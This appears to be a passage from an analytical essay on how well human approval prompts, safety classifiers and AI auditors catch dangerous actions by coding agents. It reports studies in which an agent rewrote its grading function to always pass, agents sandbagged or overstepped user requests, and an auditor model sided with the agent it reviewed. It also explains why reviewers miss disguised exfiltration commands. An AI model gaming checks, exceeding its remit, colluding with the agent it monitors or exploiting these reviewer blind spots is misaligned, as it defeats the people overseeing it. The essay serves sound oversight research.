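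The study also counts only catches. A layer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side on the harmless commands in these sessions. The 1,053 sessions may not have involved 1,053 different commands. If the vendor reused a small set, the 89% reflects auto mode's performance on that set. Anthropic sells the product and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so an independent replication would be very useful. The direction of the result is probably right, but its size depends on the people's miss rate, which can be very different in another setting.

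### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the disk.

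About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their job was to find them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, without warning, among many ordinary ones. The most likely explanation is that people can recognise a dangerous command when they look for one, but mostly don't look during ordinary work. This is an inference, because the two studies used different people and commands, and no one has varied the share of threats while holding the rest constant.

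The players' alertness also led them to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time and a harmless change of download source 59% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Developers who refused ordinary commands that often would get little work out of an agent, so they would be unlikely to continue doing so.

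Even alert players missed some threats. The most-missed command, `npm run analyze`, runs a script stored in the project under a familiar name. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, yet 64.7% of players approved the command. Overall, players missed three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that stole data or ran outside code. Asking people to pay more attention would help only if they also read more than the command itself.

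### Prompts as alarms

In Claude Code's manual mode, nearly all permission prompts are false alarms. Users approve 97% of them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish that, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests, but people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

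Users would refuse 3,000 out of 100,000 prompts. If 100 of the commands were dangerous and users caught them at the testers' rate, they would stop about 14. Only about one refusal in 220 would then prevent harm, and the rest would be corrections, changes of mind or needless caution.

Many users respond to permission prompts by turning some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (a few reports involved both). Because the study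 covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often the same habits do no harm.

The approval prompts are part of the problem. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) find in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on one line, the least informative format they reviewed. Previews of file changes give the user far more information, but products seldom offer similar previews for commands.

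In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled reviewers who tire as requests accumulate and found that more prompts can make a system less safe. The testers' figures can illustrate this. Suppose a session has 100 actions and a person catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Asking about every action then catches 11% of dangers, if they are spread evenly. A layer that asks only about the ten riskiest actions, and whose scores put 90% of the dangers among those ten, catches 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, with a tenth of the prompts. The example assumes that the prompts cause the decline, and Turan's results come from a model with no human reviewers.

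### AI auditors and the people who read their alarms

The same problem arises when people review an agent's work afterwards. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) examines language models that read agents' logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* brought the study wider attention in November 2026. Hall and Thompson reran tests that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had built from human-reviewed records. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent runs, some of which show reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) or sandbagging (hiding one's abilities).

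Hall and Thompson's best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, with false alarms held to 5% of harmless runs. Every auditor caught one agent that had rewritten its grading function to always pass its work. The sandbagging result is less certain to generalize, because researchers typically produced those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task, then editing the instructions out of its reasoning.

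OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags would be right. If the auditor catches 98% of misbehaviour and falsely flags 5% of harmless runs, that ratio holds only if about one run in 30 contains misbehaviour. If one run in 1,000 did, there would be about 51 false alarms for each catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where nearly every case matters, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. False alarms can't be told apart from catches one by one, but an operator who knows the error rates can subtract them from the total. If the auditor flags a share f of all runs, the estimated share with misbehaviour is

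(f − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If 6% of runs are flagged, the catch rate is 98% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or about 1.1%. When misbehaviour is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 6%, the same flags would be consistent with no misbehaviour.

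The study counted alarms but did not observe how people handled them, so the claim that reviewers are overwhelmed is an inference from those counts. METR's experience makes it believable. After a swarm of AI agents took part in a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR's staff had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson recount that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned readers that the models it used were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often sided with the agent it was reviewing. METR published these doubts with its findings, which is a good defence against false confidence but doesn't recover anything the models missed.

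### Whether a trusted layer makes people careless

Research on automation suggests that a safety layer might make people complacent, meaning that they monitor a machine less closely than its performance warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the machine for attention. A developer who starts an agent and turns to other work is in this situation. However, the review predates coding agents, and developers with a safety layer no longer receive the prompts they might have become complacent about. The more plausible danger is that they stop checking plans and finished work.

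*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing a layer's effect on people. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's requests. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven oversteps. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

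| Group | People | Oversteps put to the user | Share of those approved | Share of all oversteps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 238 | 40% | 60% |
| Screened by a model | 44 | 308 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 199 | 67% | 40% |

The model flagged every overstep, and 70% of its prompts should have been refused, compared with 39% when people saw every action. People still approved 46% of the oversteps, versus 40% without screening. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that screening made people careless. It also gives no sign that better-targeted prompts made them more careful.

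The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points fewer oversteps than people who reviewed every action, after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Writing rules may have made them less careful, but Yan can't separate that from other differences between the designs, and assigned some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. Some oversteps were also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved and many users would welcome.

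All three groups reported a high sense of control. The rule-writers felt no less in control than the others but blocked fewer oversteps, which is close to false confidence as defined here.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied professional developers' attitudes by interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the last figure is too low because it is self-reported.

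Of the practitioners surveyed, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and 82.2% said the same when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Several interviewees also paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox. Relaxing is sensible if the sandbox works, and becomes false confidence only if people relax more than the sandbox's record justifies. The survey relied on what people said and did not compare their behaviour with and without a safeguard.

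Usage records show people delegating more to AI agents as they gain experience, but they don't show that a safety layer caused this. Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, a month before it described auto mode. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

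The data fit complacency as well as that more favourable reading. People who approve each step have less need to interrupt, so a rise in interruptions doesn't prove closer attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) also cautions that some users may just have been adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been keener to delegate from the start.

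### How much extra exposure would cancel the gain

A miss rate takes no account of how many dangerous actions an agent proposes. If D is that number over a year and b is the miss rate, the number that run is D × b. Switching from manual review to auto mode reduces this number only while

(D with auto mode) / (D with manual review) < (b with manual review) / (b with auto mode)

On the testers' commands, the right-hand side is 86.4/11.0, or about 7.8. If an agent proposes ten dangerous commands a year, 8.6 run under manual review and 1.1 run under auto mode. If the user then gives the agent so much more unattended work that it proposes 78 a year, 8.6 run under auto mode, the same number as under manual review with the original workload.

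Dangerous actions could rise eightfold if a developer ran twice as many agents for twice as long on work that was twice as likely to go wrong. If the developer also gave the agents production passwords and each harm became four times as bad, dangerous actions would only have to double to cause the same rise in total harm.

Anthropic hasn't published how many dangerous actions its users' agents propose before and after switching to auto mode. The only related measurement is its report that auto-mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If proposed dangerous actions rose by the same 25%, the number that run would still fall by 84%. But pull requests are a poor stand-in for dangerous actions, and teams that adopted auto mode may have been busier anyway. Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours, and one customer, Nuro, uses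 it for research agents that work overnight.

The break-even point also depends heavily on which miss rates go into the sum.

| Miss rate without auto mode | Miss rate with auto mode | Rise in dangerous actions that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 86.4% (testers) | 11.0% (same commands) | 7.8-fold |
| 33.7% (players of the permission game) | 11.0% | 3.1-fold |
| 86.4% (testers) | 17% (Anthropic's 52 overeager actions) | 5.1-fold |
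| 86.4% (testers) | 81.0% (Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks) | 1.1-fold |
| 100% (checks turned off) | 11.0% | 9.1-fold |

Only the top row compares people and auto mode on the same commands, so the other rows are illustrations. The fourth row, which covers ambiguous requests, is the most worrying. Even if people missed every out-of-scope action, a 1.2-fold rise in such actions would cancel the gain from auto mode, and extra delegation could easily cause that rise.

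The usual reply is that manual review was already weak, and the testers' results support this. Someone who approves commands without reading them has already delegated the decision. A quarter of interactive sessions began with checks off, so they had no review to lose. If those sessions accounted for a quarter of all dangerous actions, and people missed 86.4% of the rest, the average miss rate before auto mode would be about 90%, and the break-even rise would be slightly above eightfold.

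But prompts also limited risk even when nobody read them, because an agent that has to wait for a click can't work through the night. Auto mode removes that limit for users who had kept manual approval, so their exposure can grow the most. Users who had turned the checks off were already working without it.

Users may also become less careful about reviewing an agent's changes afterward. Of Salerno and colleagues' 115 respondents, 73.9% said they manually review the changes an agent makes. Auto mode relies on that habit for edits inside the project folder, so those edits would go unchecked if a user skipped the review, assuming the safety layer had checked everything. A company could measure the combined effect by randomly assigning users to manual approval or auto mode and counting the harm per user over several months, including harm from work they would not otherwise have given to an agent.
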